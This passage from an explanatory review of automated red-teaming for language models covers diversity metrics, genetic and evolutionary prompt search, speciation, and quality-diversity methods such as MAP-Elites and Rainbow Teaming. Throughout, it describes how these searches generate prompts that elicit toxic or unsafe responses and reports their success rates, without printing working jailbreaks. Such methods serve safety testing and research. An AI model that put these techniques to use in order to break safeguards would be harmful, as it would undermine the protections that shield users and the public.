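NCD₁(*X*) = (*C*(*X*) − min *C*(*x*)) / max *C*(*X* without *x*),

where the minimum and maximum run over the members of the set. The *test set diameter* is the largest value of NCD₁ over the set and all its subsets. Checking every subset would take far too long, so the usual procedure starts with the full set and repeatedly removes the test whose loss reduces the compressed length least. It calculates NCD₁ at each step and keeps the largest value. The same procedure can pick a small, varied set from a large pool, by stopping when the desired number of tests is left.

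The diameter needs no embedding model and works on inputs, outputs or records of what a program did, but selecting tests with it can be slow. Feldt and colleagues took 40 to 60 minutes on a laptop to select from 1,000 inputs of a few hundred bytes each. A tester also can't tell from the score why two tests differ. Some fast compressors leave anything under 128 bytes uncompressed, which would include many short prompts. And because compression works on characters, the diameter counts a paraphrase as new material, much as self-BLEU does.

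### Cells in a grid

A tester who already knows which differences matter can list them in advance and count how many the prompts reach. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* uses a grid of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, which makes 154 cells. Each cell holds the prompt with the highest score *r* for that combination, where *r* is Llama Guard's "unsafe" probability. Two metrics summarise the grid:

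Coverage = filled cells / all cells

QD-score = sum of *r* over the filled cells

A filled cell counts toward coverage even when its prompt fails to draw an unsafe response. On the target model Gemma-2-9B, an existing set of harmful requests covered 12% of the grid, or about 18 cells, but the set's QD-score was 2.2. That is an average of 0.12 per filled cell, so most of those prompts drew safe responses.

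The QD-score corrects for this but combines the number of filled cells with their average score. A grid with all 154 cells at 0.5 scores 77, and so does a grid with 77 cells at 1.0 and the rest empty. On Llama-3.1-8B, the paper's own method scored 102.2 with 96% coverage, and a rival training method, GFlowNets, scored 80.2 with 74%. Dividing by the number of filled cells gives an average effectiveness of about 0.69 for the first and 0.70 for the second, so the paper's method scored higher only because it filled more cells. Reporting coverage next to the QD-score makes this visible. An *archive profile*, which plots the share of prompts that exceed each possible score, gives more detail.

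Both metrics also depend on the labeller that assigns prompts to cells. When a different language model relabelled the attack styles, the method's QD-score fell from 102.2 to 96.2 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 130.2 to 117.4 on Qwen2.5-7B. The method still beat the two other training methods in the comparison.

### Strategies and fixed categories

The main argument for a grid is that word and embedding metrics can miss differences in strategy. According to *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, two prompts can be far apart on those metrics and still be the same attack.

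*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared an attacker trained against a fixed target with one trained against a target that was learning to defend itself. The second attacker's prompts were 17.8% more diverse by embedding similarity. GPT-4o then sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics. The first attacker used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the second attacker's. The effective number of tactics, which gives less weight to rarely used ones, was 1.9 for the first attacker and 4.6 for the second. Embedding similarity and the effective number of tactics are on different scales, so the 17.8% increase can't be compared directly with the more than doubling in effective tactics. But the embedding result alone gives little reason to suspect that the first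 attacker relied almost entirely on one tactic.

An earlier paper on personas, also called *PersonaTeaming* (2025), tries to measure diversity of strategy without a list of tactics. It takes the embedding of each successful prompt and subtracts the embedding of the most similar unsuccessful one. The difference should represent whatever made the attack work, and the metric is the average distance between these differences. The idea is sensible, but it assumes that the unsuccessful prompt failed because of its content. A target's responses vary, so some of the differences will reflect chance.

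Lists and grids have the opposite limitation, because they capture only the categories their designers chose. In the 154-cell grid, two quite different role-play attacks on the same topic count as one. The judge must give every attack one of the 11 style labels, even if none fits, so a new strategy may not show up at all. The size of the cells is also arbitrary. If the designers split every style in two, coverage by the same stored prompts could fall from 98% to 49%. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* acknowledges that a different taxonomy could change the scores, and leaves a systematic test to future work.

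I would expect a careful evaluation to use both approaches.

### Clusters of failures

Categories can also come from the failures themselves. Sorokin and colleagues pool the failures from every method in a comparison and embed each prompt together with the target's response. They then use a clustering algorithm to group similar failures, trying several numbers of clusters and keeping the number that separates the groups best.

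To compare methods fairly, they draw equally large random samples of failures from each, as large as the smallest number that any method found. They repeat this 20 times and average two metrics. *Cluster coverage* is the share of clusters with at least one failure in the sample. *Normalized entropy* measures how evenly the failures are spread:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ / log *K*,

where *p*ₖ is the share of the sample in cluster *k* and *K* is the number of clusters. Suppose there are four clusters and 20 sampled failures. If the clusters contain 17, 1, 1 and 1 failures, coverage is 100% but *H* is only 0.42. With five failures in each, coverage is still 100% and *H* is 1.

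In tests of an industrial car-control assistant running on GPT-5, two methods had similar cluster coverage but different entropy. Combinatorial testing, which tries planned combinations of features, covered 86% of the clusters, and a genetic search without a diversity objective covered 87%. Entropy was 80% for combinatorial testing and 89% for the genetic search, so the failures found by combinatorial testing were more concentrated in a few clusters.

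Comparing equal-sized samples prevents a method from looking diverse just because it found more failures. But a method that finds five times as many failures may reach rare clusters that a small sample misses, and the comparison doesn't count them. The clusters include only kinds of failure that at least one method found, so 100% coverage doesn't mean that the tests have found everything. Estimating what remains unseen requires other statistics.

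### Does diversity predict faults?

Software testers value diverse tests because they expect them to find more faults. Feldt and colleagues tested this expectation on four programs: JEuclid, which draws equations; ROME, which reads news feeds; NanoXML, which reads structured text; and Replace, which finds and replaces patterns. For the first three, they measured how much of the program's code the tests ran. At set sizes of 10, 25 and 50 inputs, sets with a larger diameter tended to cover more code, with rank correlations between 0.26 and 0.82.

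Feldt and colleagues then selected inputs from a pool of 250, by diameter or at random, and counted how many it took to reach 95% of the best achievable coverage. They estimated the best achievable coverage with a method that ran every input and, at each step, added the one that covered the most new code. Selection by diameter needed far fewer inputs than random selection, but it almost always picked the longest inputs first, and long inputs run more code whether or not they are diverse. They therefore repeated the experiment with inputs of 90 to 110 bytes.

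| Program | By diameter, any length | Random, any length | By diameter, similar length | Random, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEuclid | 6.8 | 39.2 | 40.9 | 135.3 |
| NanoXML | 8.7 | 43.1 | 19.4 | 38.2 |
| ROME | 3.0 | 13.1 | 21.7 | 51.0 |

The advantage shrank, but the sets were still 49% to 70% smaller than random ones. Comparisons of prompt sets need the same control, because attack prompts vary greatly in length.

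Testers run more code in order to find faults, but Feldt and colleagues measured fault detection directly in only one program, Replace. They used 32 versions of it, each with one deliberately inserted fault. Selecting tests by diameter reached 95% of the best achievable fault detection with 45% fewer tests than random selection. This supports the testers' intuition, but Replace has only 538 lines of code.

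Aghababaeyan and colleagues studied neural networks, which are closer to language models because their failures can't be traced to a faulty line of code. They used five image-recognition networks and four sets of images, including handwritten digits, clothes and house numbers. To estimate the number of faults, they clustered the images that each network misclassified and treated each cluster as one fault. They checked this by retraining two networks on most of the images in one cluster at a time. The retrained networks correctly classified 67% and 69% of that cluster's remaining images, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters, so the clusters correspond to partly separate problems.

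Next, they drew 60 random sets of images at each of several sizes from 100 to 1,000 and compared each set's geometric diversity with the number of fault clusters it reached. The rank correlations were between 0.25 and 0.39 for the digits, the clothes and one of the two networks trained on everyday objects. The relationship is real but weak, since even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 15% of the variation in rank. Metrics based on which neurons a set activates, the usual counterpart of code coverage, showed no consistent relationship with faults.

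In preliminary experiments, the diversity of a set of images predicted how many different faults the set would reveal in a network, but it did not correlate with the share of images that the network misclassified. If prompts behave the same way, a more diverse set would probably not have a higher attack success rate.

A diversity metric that works for one kind of input may be useless for another. The compression distance had worked for Feldt and colleagues, but when Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried it on images, its average score stayed between 0.9895 and 0.9913 as the number of image classes in a set rose from one to ten. Scoring 100 images also took about an hour, and they dropped the metric from their later experiments.

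For language models, the closest evidence comes from Sorokin and colleagues. In their safety tests, rewarding prompts for their distance from earlier failures raised average cluster coverage from 50% to 58% or 60%, depending on the version. But the clusters are based on the text of both the prompt and the response, so more varied prompts will tend to fall into more clusters even if the target fails for the same reason each time.

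Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for a similar problem by clustering all their test images, including those the network had classified correctly. They then tested whether sets that covered more of these general clusters also covered more fault clusters. They found no significant positive correlation, which makes it less likely that the fault clusters merely reflected the variety of the images. Red teamers could run the same check by clustering all the prompts they tried, including those the target refused.

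## How do genetic algorithms search for adversarial prompts?

A genetic algorithm starts with a population of candidates, often chosen at random, and improves it over many rounds, called *generations*. Each generation has four steps:

1. *Selection* picks parents, favouring candidates with high fitness. In a *tournament*, for example, the algorithm draws two candidates at random and keeps the fitter one.
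2. *Crossover* combines parts of two parents into a child.
3. *Mutation* makes a small change to the child.
4. *Survival* decides which parents and children enter the next generation, once the target has responded to the new prompts and the judge has scored them.

If the candidates are rows of numbers, the algorithm can cut two parents at the same position and swap the pieces. This rarely works with sentences. Cutting "Find me a cheap Italian restaurant" and "Is there a garage open on Sundays" after the fourth word and swapping the endings produces "Find me a cheap open on Sundays" and "Is there a garage Italian restaurant". Methods for prompts therefore either evolve something other than text or use a language model for most of the rewriting.

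### Evolving features or evolving text

Sorokin and colleagues apply crossover and mutation to a row of features that describes a request, and a generator model then turns the row into a sentence. Fixed rules repair combinations that make no sense, such as by deleting the cuisine from a request for a car repair shop. Different rows can still produce nearly the same sentence, so the search also removes requests whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.8.

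This encoding keeps the children readable and shows exactly what changed between generations. But the search can only explore the features and values its designers defined. In the safety tests, eight features gave 5,600 combinations. An attack that depends on anything else can appear only if the generator happens to write it.

Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025), in *How Toxic Can You Get?*, evolve the prompt text itself. Their method, EvoTox, keeps one parent prompt at a time. In each generation, a mutator rewrites the parent five times, aiming each time at a different kind of toxicity, such as insults or sexism. The target responds to all five rewrites, Google's Perspective API scores the responses, and the best rewrite replaces the parent if it scores at least as high. The search ends after ten generations, or 50 tests. This is a (1 + λ) evolution strategy, with one parent and λ = 5 mutants.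 It is closely related to the genetic algorithm, but Corbo and colleagues left out crossover because it doesn't map naturally onto meaningful prompts.

A search with a single parent can easily get stuck on a local optimum. To help the search escape, one version of EvoTox halves every score above 0.35, the average level at which preliminary runs stopped improving. A parent whose response scored 0.40 then counts as 0.20, so a rewrite that scores 0.30 can replace it. A separate archive keeps the best prompts found so far.

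Corbo and colleagues compared the versions on 11 pairings of target and mutator, with 100 runs each. The version with halved scores, which also gives the mutator the parent's score, reached the highest single score in 54% of the pairings, compared with 36% for a version that only gives the mutator the score and 9% for the plain version. But the three versions' overall results hardly differed, and the highest of 100 scores depends partly on luck. Giving the mutator the previous five rounds as well made the results clearly worse in ten of the 11 pairings, possibly because the long context distracted it.

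EvoTox also scored far higher than a random search with the same number of tests. But the random search sampled unmodified questions from a published dataset, while EvoTox asked its mutator for rewrites that would provoke toxic responses. The rewriting alone may account for part of the advantage, and the comparison can't separate its effect from selection's.

### A population of prompts

*ToxSearch* evolves a population of prompts using crossover and mutation. One of its two crossover operators splits both parent prompts into sentences, pairs those with similar meanings, and puts the matching sentences together in the child. The other uses a language model to merge the parents. Given "Find me a cheap Italian restaurant" and "Is there a trattoria nearby?", the first operator would place one request after the other, while the second might produce "Is there a cheap trattoria nearby?" The ten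 mutation operators include replacing a word with a synonym or antonym, paraphrasing, adding typing errors, and translating the prompt into Hindi and back.

Prompts that score at least 70% of the best score so far form an elite, and the search drops those that score 3% of it or less. If the best score is 0.50, a prompt needs at least 0.35 to join the elite and drops out at 0.015 or below. The search normally draws one parent from the elite and one from the other survivors. It adds a second non-elite parent to explore more widely when the best score has stalled, and a second elite parent when the average score is falling.

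In ten runs against Llama 3.1 8B, children scored lower on average than the parents they were compared with, regardless of which operator produced them. Only 2% to 8% of attempts produced an elite prompt. Progress therefore depends on selecting the few children that improve.

*ToxSearch* recommends small word-level changes as the most reliable operators, based mostly on how often each operator failed. The mutator did not return a usable prompt in 5% of antonym replacements, 40% of paraphrases and 56% of mergers, partly because its own safety training made it refuse some requests. The operators differed less clearly in how often they produced elite prompts, with only one of the 66 pairwise comparisons being significant.

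The study then tried 437 elite prompts on six other models, where average toxicity was 30% to 54% lower than on the original target. This probably overstates how poorly the prompts transfer. Each prompt became elite because a single response from the original target scored high, so the average would probably have dropped in a second test on that model too.

### Two methods from 2023

AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer brought evolutionary search to adversarial prompts before EvoTox and ToxSearch. *ToxSearch* describes AutoDAN as a hierarchical genetic algorithm because it applies crossover to both sentences and paragraphs, while a language model mutates the text and keeps it fluent. According to Corbo and colleagues, AutoDAN's fitness function uses the target's token probabilities to estimate how likely the target is to answer a prompt without refusing. Two refused prompts can therefore get different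 scores, which helps the search leave a plateau. However, the tester needs access to those probabilities.

When Corbo and colleagues compared AutoDAN with EvoTox, AutoDAN had the lowest refusal rate, but responses to its prompts scored much lower for toxicity than responses to EvoTox's. Each method did well on its own fitness function, since AutoDAN had optimised for avoiding refusals and EvoTox for toxicity.

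GPTFuzzer adapts *fuzzing*, a software testing technique that feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs. It starts with adversarial prompts written by people and rewords them while trying to preserve their meaning. *ToxSearch* cites success rates above 85% for GPTFuzzer on ChatGPT and Llama 2.

Some research from 2026, such as that of Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RedDarwin*, evolves whole attack procedures instead of individual prompts.

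### Premature convergence

Selection reduces variety even when nothing else goes wrong. Suppose one of 20 prompts is fitter than the rest, and the algorithm fills each new generation with the winners of two-way tournaments. If copies of that prompt make up a share *p* of the population, their expected share in the next generation is

1 − (1 − *p*)²,

because a copy wins every tournament it enters. Starting from 5%, the share grows to 10%, 19%, 34%, 56%, 81% and 96% in six generations. Mutation adds some variety, but if the changes are small, the population still consists of close relatives. Crossover then achieves little, because combining two nearly identical parents gives another prompt much like them.

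Vogel, Tran and Grunske (2019), in *Does Diversity Improve the Test Suite Generation for Mobile Applications?*, measured this loss of diversity in Sapienz, a tool that tests Android apps with sequences of actions such as taps. They ran it on five apps for 40 generations, with a population of 50 test suites. The distance between two suites is the number of actions in which they differ, up to 2,500. The average distance fell steeply over the first 25 generations, and some suites became exact duplicates. The search then stopped finding better suites.

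The size of the drop is uncertain because Vogel and colleagues report two sets of figures that don't match. In one, the average distance fell from over 1,500 to under 200. In the other, it fell from about 0.9 of the maximum to roughly 0.3 to 0.4. Both show a large loss of variety.

An algorithm that looks for a single best solution should converge once it finds that solution, but convergence is premature if better solutions remain elsewhere. Red teamers have another reason to avoid convergence, because even a population of highly successful prompts may reveal only one weakness. An early version of ToxSearch had both problems. Its fixed-size population quickly settled on one topic and found no toxic responses.

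### Niches, restarts and novelty

*Niching* limits competition between similar candidates. In *fitness sharing*, candidates that lie close together split their fitness. Suppose the car assistant handles four slangy restaurant requests badly, so each has a fitness of 0.8, while a polite bakery request has a fitness of 0.3. Sharing equally leaves each restaurant request with 0.2, so the bakery request becomes the fittest in the population. *Fitness clearing* keeps the best few candidates within a chosen distance of each other and removes the rest. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024) uses clearing to test autonomous driving systems, and describes it as simpler than sharing and among the most effective options in earlier studies.

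*Speciation* sorts the population into groups of similar candidates (species) and normally chooses parents from the same species. This gives a new kind of prompt time to improve before it must compete with the best prompts of other kinds. The tester doesn't have to list the categories in advance, as they would for the grid in MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm.

A *restart* replaces much of the population with new candidates. *NAAMSE* (Pai, Shah and Patel, 2026) uses something similar to test AI agents. When an attack scores poorly, or can't score any higher, the search jumps to a different cluster in a large collection of prompts. A version that could only mutate its current prompt mostly stayed at scores around 53 out of 100 and averaged 55. A version that could only jump or look for similar prompts averaged 43, and the full system averaged 80. Each version was run only once, for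 ten iterations, so the results are weak evidence for this approach.

*Novelty search* rewards candidates for differing from those found before. Its usual score is the average distance from a candidate *x* to its *k* nearest neighbours μ₁, …, μₖ, among current and earlier candidates:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ).

If the three nearest neighbours are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 away, the novelty score is their mean, 0.4. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) proposed novelty search for *deceptive* problems, in which following the fitness function leads away from the solution. A maze can be deceptive if a dead end runs close to the exit, because a search that rewards closeness to the exit will stay there. In the paper's experiments, novelty search, which ignores the objective, significantly outperformed objective-based search at getting through a maze and at making a two-legged robot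 walk.

Prompts are a harder case for pure novelty search because there is no end of unusual text and most of it is harmless. A search that ignores the judge could use its whole query budget on prompts that are new but useless. Testers more often combine the two rewards. *Combining Neuroevolution with the Search for Novelty* (2024) added a novelty reward to a tool that generates tests for games. This helped the tests reach more of the code in a study of two games written in Scratch, a programming language for beginners. According to *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020), combining the rewards weakens the pressure towards high fitness in exchange for a more varied population.

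### Do the remedies help?

Vogel and colleagues made four changes to Sapienz at once to keep its test suites diverse. They generated 100 initial suites and kept the 50 that differed most, removed duplicates, and reserved 15 of the 50 places in each generation for the suites furthest from the others. If the average distance between suites fell to half its initial value, the search created a batch of new suites and kept the most distant ones.

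In one run on each of 66 apps, the modified tool found 141 different crashes and the original found 119, with 90 found by both. The modified tool covered about the same amount of code but took an average of 118 minutes per app, compared with 101 for the original. Vogel and colleagues then repeated the comparison 20 times on each of ten other apps, which is a better test because repetition reduces the effect of chance. The modified tool found significantly more crashes on only two of those apps and covered significantly more code on three.

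They suspect that the runs were too short. Each had ten generations, but the original tool had taken about 25 to stagnate, so the remedies may have addressed a problem that hadn't yet appeared. *Measuring and Maintaining Population Diversity in Search-Based Unit Test Generation* (Albunian, Fraser and Sudholt, 2020) is compatible with this explanation. It found that, in tests of individual pieces of code, more diversity didn't improve coverage in general but sometimes helped once a search had stagnated.

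### Speciation in ToxSearch

Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, added species to ToxSearch. They measure the distance between two prompts as

*d* = 0.7 × *d*(prompts) + 0.3 × *d*(responses),

where the first part compares the embeddings of the prompts and the second compares eight moderation scores of the responses, including toxicity and threats. If two prompts are 0.2 apart in meaning and their responses are 0.5 apart, the distance is 0.29. This is above the threshold of 0.25, so the prompts don't count as similar, although they would if only their meaning mattered.

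The fittest prompt in each species acts as its leader, and new prompts join a species if they are close enough to its leader. Prompts that are not close enough to any leader go into a reserve, where they can start new species. Each species holds at most 25 prompts. If a species has supplied parents but made no progress for seven generations, it stops supplying them, which saves queries for other species.

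In five runs of each method, the best toxicity score was about 0.73 with species and 0.47 without. The median of the ten highest scores was 0.66 with species and 0.45 without. The prompts also covered more topics with species. The gain in toxicity was limited to the highest-scoring prompts, since 95% of prompts scored below about 0.3 with either method. Both methods ran for 50 generations, but they may not have made the same number of queries.

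A follow-up, *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), describes each species as a distinct attack strategy. But a species is only a group of prompts that meet some rule for similarity, and a different rule would produce different groups.

### What counts as a species?

In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell tested how much the rule for grouping prompts into species matters. They combined two ways to measure similarity with two ways to form groups, and compared the four resulting configurations with a baseline version of ToxSearch that had no species.

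The first similarity measure, called MiniLM after the embedding model, is the cosine similarity of the prompts' embeddings. The second uses *natural language inference* (NLI), in which a model estimates whether one text implies another. The distance is 1 minus the average of the estimates in the two directions. For example, "Find me a cheap Italian restaurant" might imply "Find me a restaurant" with a score of 0.9, while the reverse might score only 0.3, giving a distance of 0.4. Implication is less clearly defined for requests than for statements, so it was uncertain whether this measure would suit prompts.

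The first grouping method is the *leader-follower* rule described above. The second, *incremental DBSCAN*, connects prompts that have enough close neighbours and treats each connected group as a species. Suppose prompt B is 0.08 from both A and C, and A and C are 0.15 apart. With a threshold of 0.10 and A as leader, the leader-follower rule excludes C from A's species. DBSCAN can put all three in one species because B links A to C. A long chain of such links can put prompts with little in common in the same species.

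Before the main experiment, Shelar and Desell applied the grouping rules to 3,139 prompts from earlier runs. Under DBSCAN, 1.7% of the grouped prompts were off-topic for their species with MiniLM and 80.6% with NLI. In the NLI case, a single species contained 96% of all grouped prompts. Under the leader-follower rule, the off-topic share was 0.14% with MiniLM and 6.6% with NLI.

The main experiment ran each of the five methods ten times, with 2,000 unique prompts per run and the same 50 starting prompts. Llama 3.1 8B was both the mutator and the target. An OpenAI moderation model scored how far each response involved illicit activity, and this score was the prompt's fitness. The main outcome was the average fitness of the 50 best prompts in each run.

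| Method | Median top-50 fitness | Median number of species | Median share of grouped prompts in the largest species |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, DBSCAN | 0.80 | 55 | 20.5% |
| NLI, DBSCAN | 0.80 | 2 | 99.5% |
| MiniLM, leader-follower | 0.69 | 89 | 4.0% |
| NLI, leader-follower | 0.63 | 60.5 | 7.0% |
| No species | 0.60 | – | – |

DBSCAN had the higher medians, but ten runs weren't enough to show that it searches better. Its estimated advantage over the leader-follower rule, which isn't the difference between the medians, was 0.050 with MiniLM (95% interval from −0.113 to 0.215) and 0.156 with NLI (from −0.004 to 0.315). Both intervals include zero. The two rules also differ in which prompts they keep and allow as parents, so even a clear advantage might not have come from how they group prompts. All four speciated versions had higher medians than the baseline, but Shelar and Desell give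 no intervals for that comparison, so the result is only suggestive.

The 50 best prompts became less diverse in every configuration as the search went on. Part of this decline is built into the measurement. After the first 50 evaluations, the top 50 are the 50 starting prompts, which come from four datasets and cover many topics, and any selection by fitness will probably narrow that set. Neither grouping rule consistently slowed the decline, and the intervals for the difference in diversity include zero.

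The NLI and DBSCAN configuration tied for the highest median fitness, even though nearly all its grouped prompts belonged to one species. This is possible because the top-50 score counts every prompt separately, so 50 paraphrases of one successful prompt score as high as 50 different attacks.

The two DBSCAN configurations reached the same median but differed in their highest-scoring prompts, those with fitness between 0.9 and 1.0. With MiniLM, 21 species had their best prompt in this range, and they covered 20 topics. With NLI, 70 prompts outside any species scored that high, but they covered only seven topics, and 34 of them were associated with the same starting prompt. Shelar and Desell based the topics on the starting prompts, so the topic counts are weak evidence of whether the attacks used different strategies.

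A high best score doesn't show that a search stayed diverse, since a spread-out population and a collapsed one both reached 0.80. A large number of species doesn't show it either, since the leader-follower rule with MiniLM produced the most species, but its best prompts weren't reliably more varied than those of the other configurations. Shelar and Desell recommend reporting fitness together with population structure, the semantic diversity of the best prompts and the range of topics.

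## How does quality-diversity search fill a grid of different attacks?

In quality-diversity search, the tester usually chooses the groups of prompts in advance, whereas speciation leaves the grouping to an algorithm. The goal is to find the best prompt in each group. Most quality-diversity methods for adversarial prompts build on MAP-Elites, an algorithm from evolutionary robotics.

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, start with a fitness function and a few features that interest the user, such as a robot's height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges or categories gives a grid. Each cell holds one solution, its *elite*. The search then works as follows:

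1. Generate some random solutions, score them and put each in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in the same cell, keep the fittest.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make a slightly changed copy of its elite.
3. Measure the new solution's features and fitness.
4. If the matching cell is empty, store the new solution there. Otherwise, replace the elite only if the new solution is fitter.
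5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The result is the whole grid, which tells the user how fit a solution of each kind can be.

### One candidate in a small grid

Suppose a tester sorts requests to the car assistant by venue and tone. Each elite has a score from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the assistant handled the request worse.

| | Polite | Neutral | Slangy |
|---|---|---|---|
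| Restaurant | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Bakery | 0.30 | empty | 0.55 |
| Garage | empty | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The search happens to pick the slangy bakery request. The mutator changes the bakery to a garage and keeps the slang, and the assistant handles the new request badly enough to score 0.60. The new request belongs in the slangy garage cell, where it replaces an elite that scores only 0.40. It doesn't have to compete with the slangy restaurant request, which scores 0.80.

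If the new request had scored 0.30, the search would have discarded it. The search would have kept a polite garage request with any score, because that cell is empty. The replacement leaves coverage at seven of nine cells and raises the QD-score from 2.75 to 2.95.

In this example, a bakery request led to a better garage request. Mouret and Clune call this "goal switching" and give it as a reason to search all the cells together. They cite a 2015 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did.

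Some cells may stay empty, either because the search missed a solution or because none exists. On a grid of politeness and insults, for example, no request could be both very polite and full of insults. The tester can't tell from the grid alone which explanation is right.

### Maps of failing digits and roads

Software testers used MAP-Elites on neural networks before red teamers used it on prompts. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) used it to test a self-driving car in a simulator and a network that recognises handwritten digits.

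For the digits, the fitness function is the network's confidence in the correct digit minus its highest confidence in any other digit. If the network is shown a handwritten 5 and its confidence is 0.55 for a 5 and 0.40 for a 6, the score is 0.15. A negative score means the network has misread the digit. The search looks for low scores, so it can move closer to a misreading even while the network's answers are all still correct.

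Zohdinasab and colleagues chose the features by looking at the images. Three of them labelled 630 digits for boldness, smoothness, breaks in the line and tilt, then looked for formulas that matched their labels. Counting the light pixels worked for boldness (a correlation of 0.67), and adding up the gaps between separate strokes worked for breaks in the line (0.90). The team dropped smoothness because, in a pilot study, the labellers gave similar ratings to only 66% of the images and the best formula had a correlation of 0.05.

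The experiments began with handwritten fives. For each cell, the team calculated the share of generated digits that the network misread. The network was very likely to misread thin fives that leaned to the left. Bold fives were hard to recognise when part of the stroke closed into a circle, which made them look like a six or a nine. A developer could use these results to choose new training images.

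In one-hour runs, DeepHyperion found misread digits in more than 100 cells for every pair of features. With boldness and tilt as the features, it found an average of 7,292 misread digits per run. Two other tools, DLFuzz and DeepJanus, found 111 and 43, respectively. DeepJanus looks for inputs on the border between right and wrong answers, so its low total doesn't mean it failed at its own task.

The driving maps are harder to interpret. Zohdinasab and colleagues show three, and two have a clear region where the car usually fails. Both of these use the car's average distance from the centre of its lane as a feature. Since the fitness function measures how close the car comes to leaving the lane, these maps partly show that cars near the edge tend to cross it. The third map uses only the number of turns and the sharpness of the tightest one, and has no such region. A grid for prompts would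 have the same overlap between a feature and the fitness function if one of its features described how harmful the response was.

### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan and colleagues brought quality-diversity search to adversarial prompts with Rainbow Teaming. Their grid has ten risk categories, such as fraud and cybercrime, and ten attack styles, such as slang and role play. Each round has six steps:

1. Pick a stored prompt at random as the parent.
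2. Choose a target cell for the new prompt, favouring cells with weak prompts.
3. Have the mutator rewrite the parent for the target cell's risk category, then rewrite the result for its attack style.
4. Discard the candidate if its wording is too close to the parent's.
5. Send the candidate to the target model.
6. Have the judge compare the response with the one stored in the target cell, using the pairwise method described earlier, and keep the prompt that drew the more unsafe response.

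Pala, Toh and colleagues (2025), in *FERRET*, which modifies Rainbow Teaming, write the rule for step 2 as a formula. The probability of choosing cell *z* is

*p*(*z*) = exp((1 − *f*(*z*)) / *T*) / Σ exp((1 − *f*(*y*)) / *T*),

where *f* is the fitness of a cell's prompt and the sum runs over all cells *y*. The temperature *T* controls how strongly the search favours weak cells. Samvelyan and colleagues set it to 0.1. At that value, a cell with a fitness of 0.5 is about 148 times as likely to come up as one with a fitness of 1. They use Llama Guard's "unsafe" probability as the fitness, but only to choose target cells.

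Ordinary MAP-Elites creates a solution and then measures which cell it belongs in, whereas Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell first and doesn't check that the resulting prompt belongs there. According to Samvelyan and colleagues, this avoids classifier errors, keeps the mutator from neglecting whole categories, and spends less effort on cells that already have effective prompts. But it depends on the mutator following its instructions.

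After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the 100 stored prompts successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These figures are averages over three runs. The models were small, dated from 2023 and 2024, and received the prompts without a *system prompt* (standing instructions that come before the user's message). Adding Llama 2's original system prompt, which stressed safety, lowered the success rate on Llama 2-chat 7B from 92% to 51%.

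These percentages count only the final prompts, each of which took many attempts to find. The paper gives batch sizes of both 16 and 32 prompts per iteration, so a run could send up to 32,000 or 64,000 candidates to the target, an average of 320 or 640 per cell. The archive also stores the response that got each prompt into its cell, so a prompt can stay there because of one lucky response.

Prompts from a grid filled on one model may work poorly on another. When Samvelyan and colleagues tried the prompts found on Mistral 7B against Llama 2-chat 7B, only 1% succeeded in any of four attempts. By the same measure, 64% of the prompts found on Llama 2-chat 7B succeeded against Mistral 7B.

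### Do prompts from one cell help in another?

Mouret and Clune note that MAP-Elites would be unnecessary if a search could move directly from one cell to the next, because it could then try every cell. A language model that can write a prompt for any requested topic and style comes close to allowing this, so a tester might ask it for 100 prompts directly and skip the evolutionary search.

Samvelyan and colleagues tested this with two *ablations*, experiments that remove part of a method to see what it contributes. The first wrote every candidate from scratch instead of using the archive. The second kept the archive but had each child compete for its parent's cell, so no prompt could move to another category. Full Rainbow Teaming had a higher success rate than either version on Llama 2-chat 7B.

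This suggests that earlier prompts are useful starting points, or *stepping stones*, for prompts in other cells. The second ablation is less conclusive than the first, though. If the parent is already a slangy prompt about fraud, an instruction to make it slangy and about fraud gives the mutator little to change. The search may then discard more children for being too similar to their parents, which would make this version perform worse even if exchange between cells had no value.

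The team also searched for trivia questions that Llama 2-chat 7B answers wrongly, on a grid of topic, question word and length. A question scored 1 if a larger model answered it better, and the search could fill empty cells with other questions, scored at 0.1. Reusing earlier questions raised the average fitness from 0.79 to 0.91 and coverage from 90% to 97%. It also lowered self-BLEU, which measures how much wording the questions share, from 0.60 to 0.50. Without reuse, most of the cells left empty were for short questions, perhaps because the search couldn't shorten an existing question over several rounds.

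### A full grid of near-copies

If prompts can move between cells, nearly the same prompt can end up in several of them, especially since the categories overlap. For example, a prompt about a scam could count as fraud or as criminal planning. Rainbow Teaming therefore uses a *similarity filter*, which discards a candidate if its BLEU similarity to its parent is above 0.6. The filter removes about 24% of candidates.

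Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search with and without the filter:

| Measure | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, judged by GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| BERTScore (similarity of word embeddings) | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared word sequence, allowing gaps) | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Compression ratio | 3.10 | 6.35 |

Higher values mean more repetition on every measure except the success rate. Without the filter, the search reused its most effective prompts in many cells. Almost every prompt worked, but the archive's text compressed to about a sixth of its original size, compared with a third with the filter. A tester who looked only at coverage and success would have preferred the more repetitive archive.

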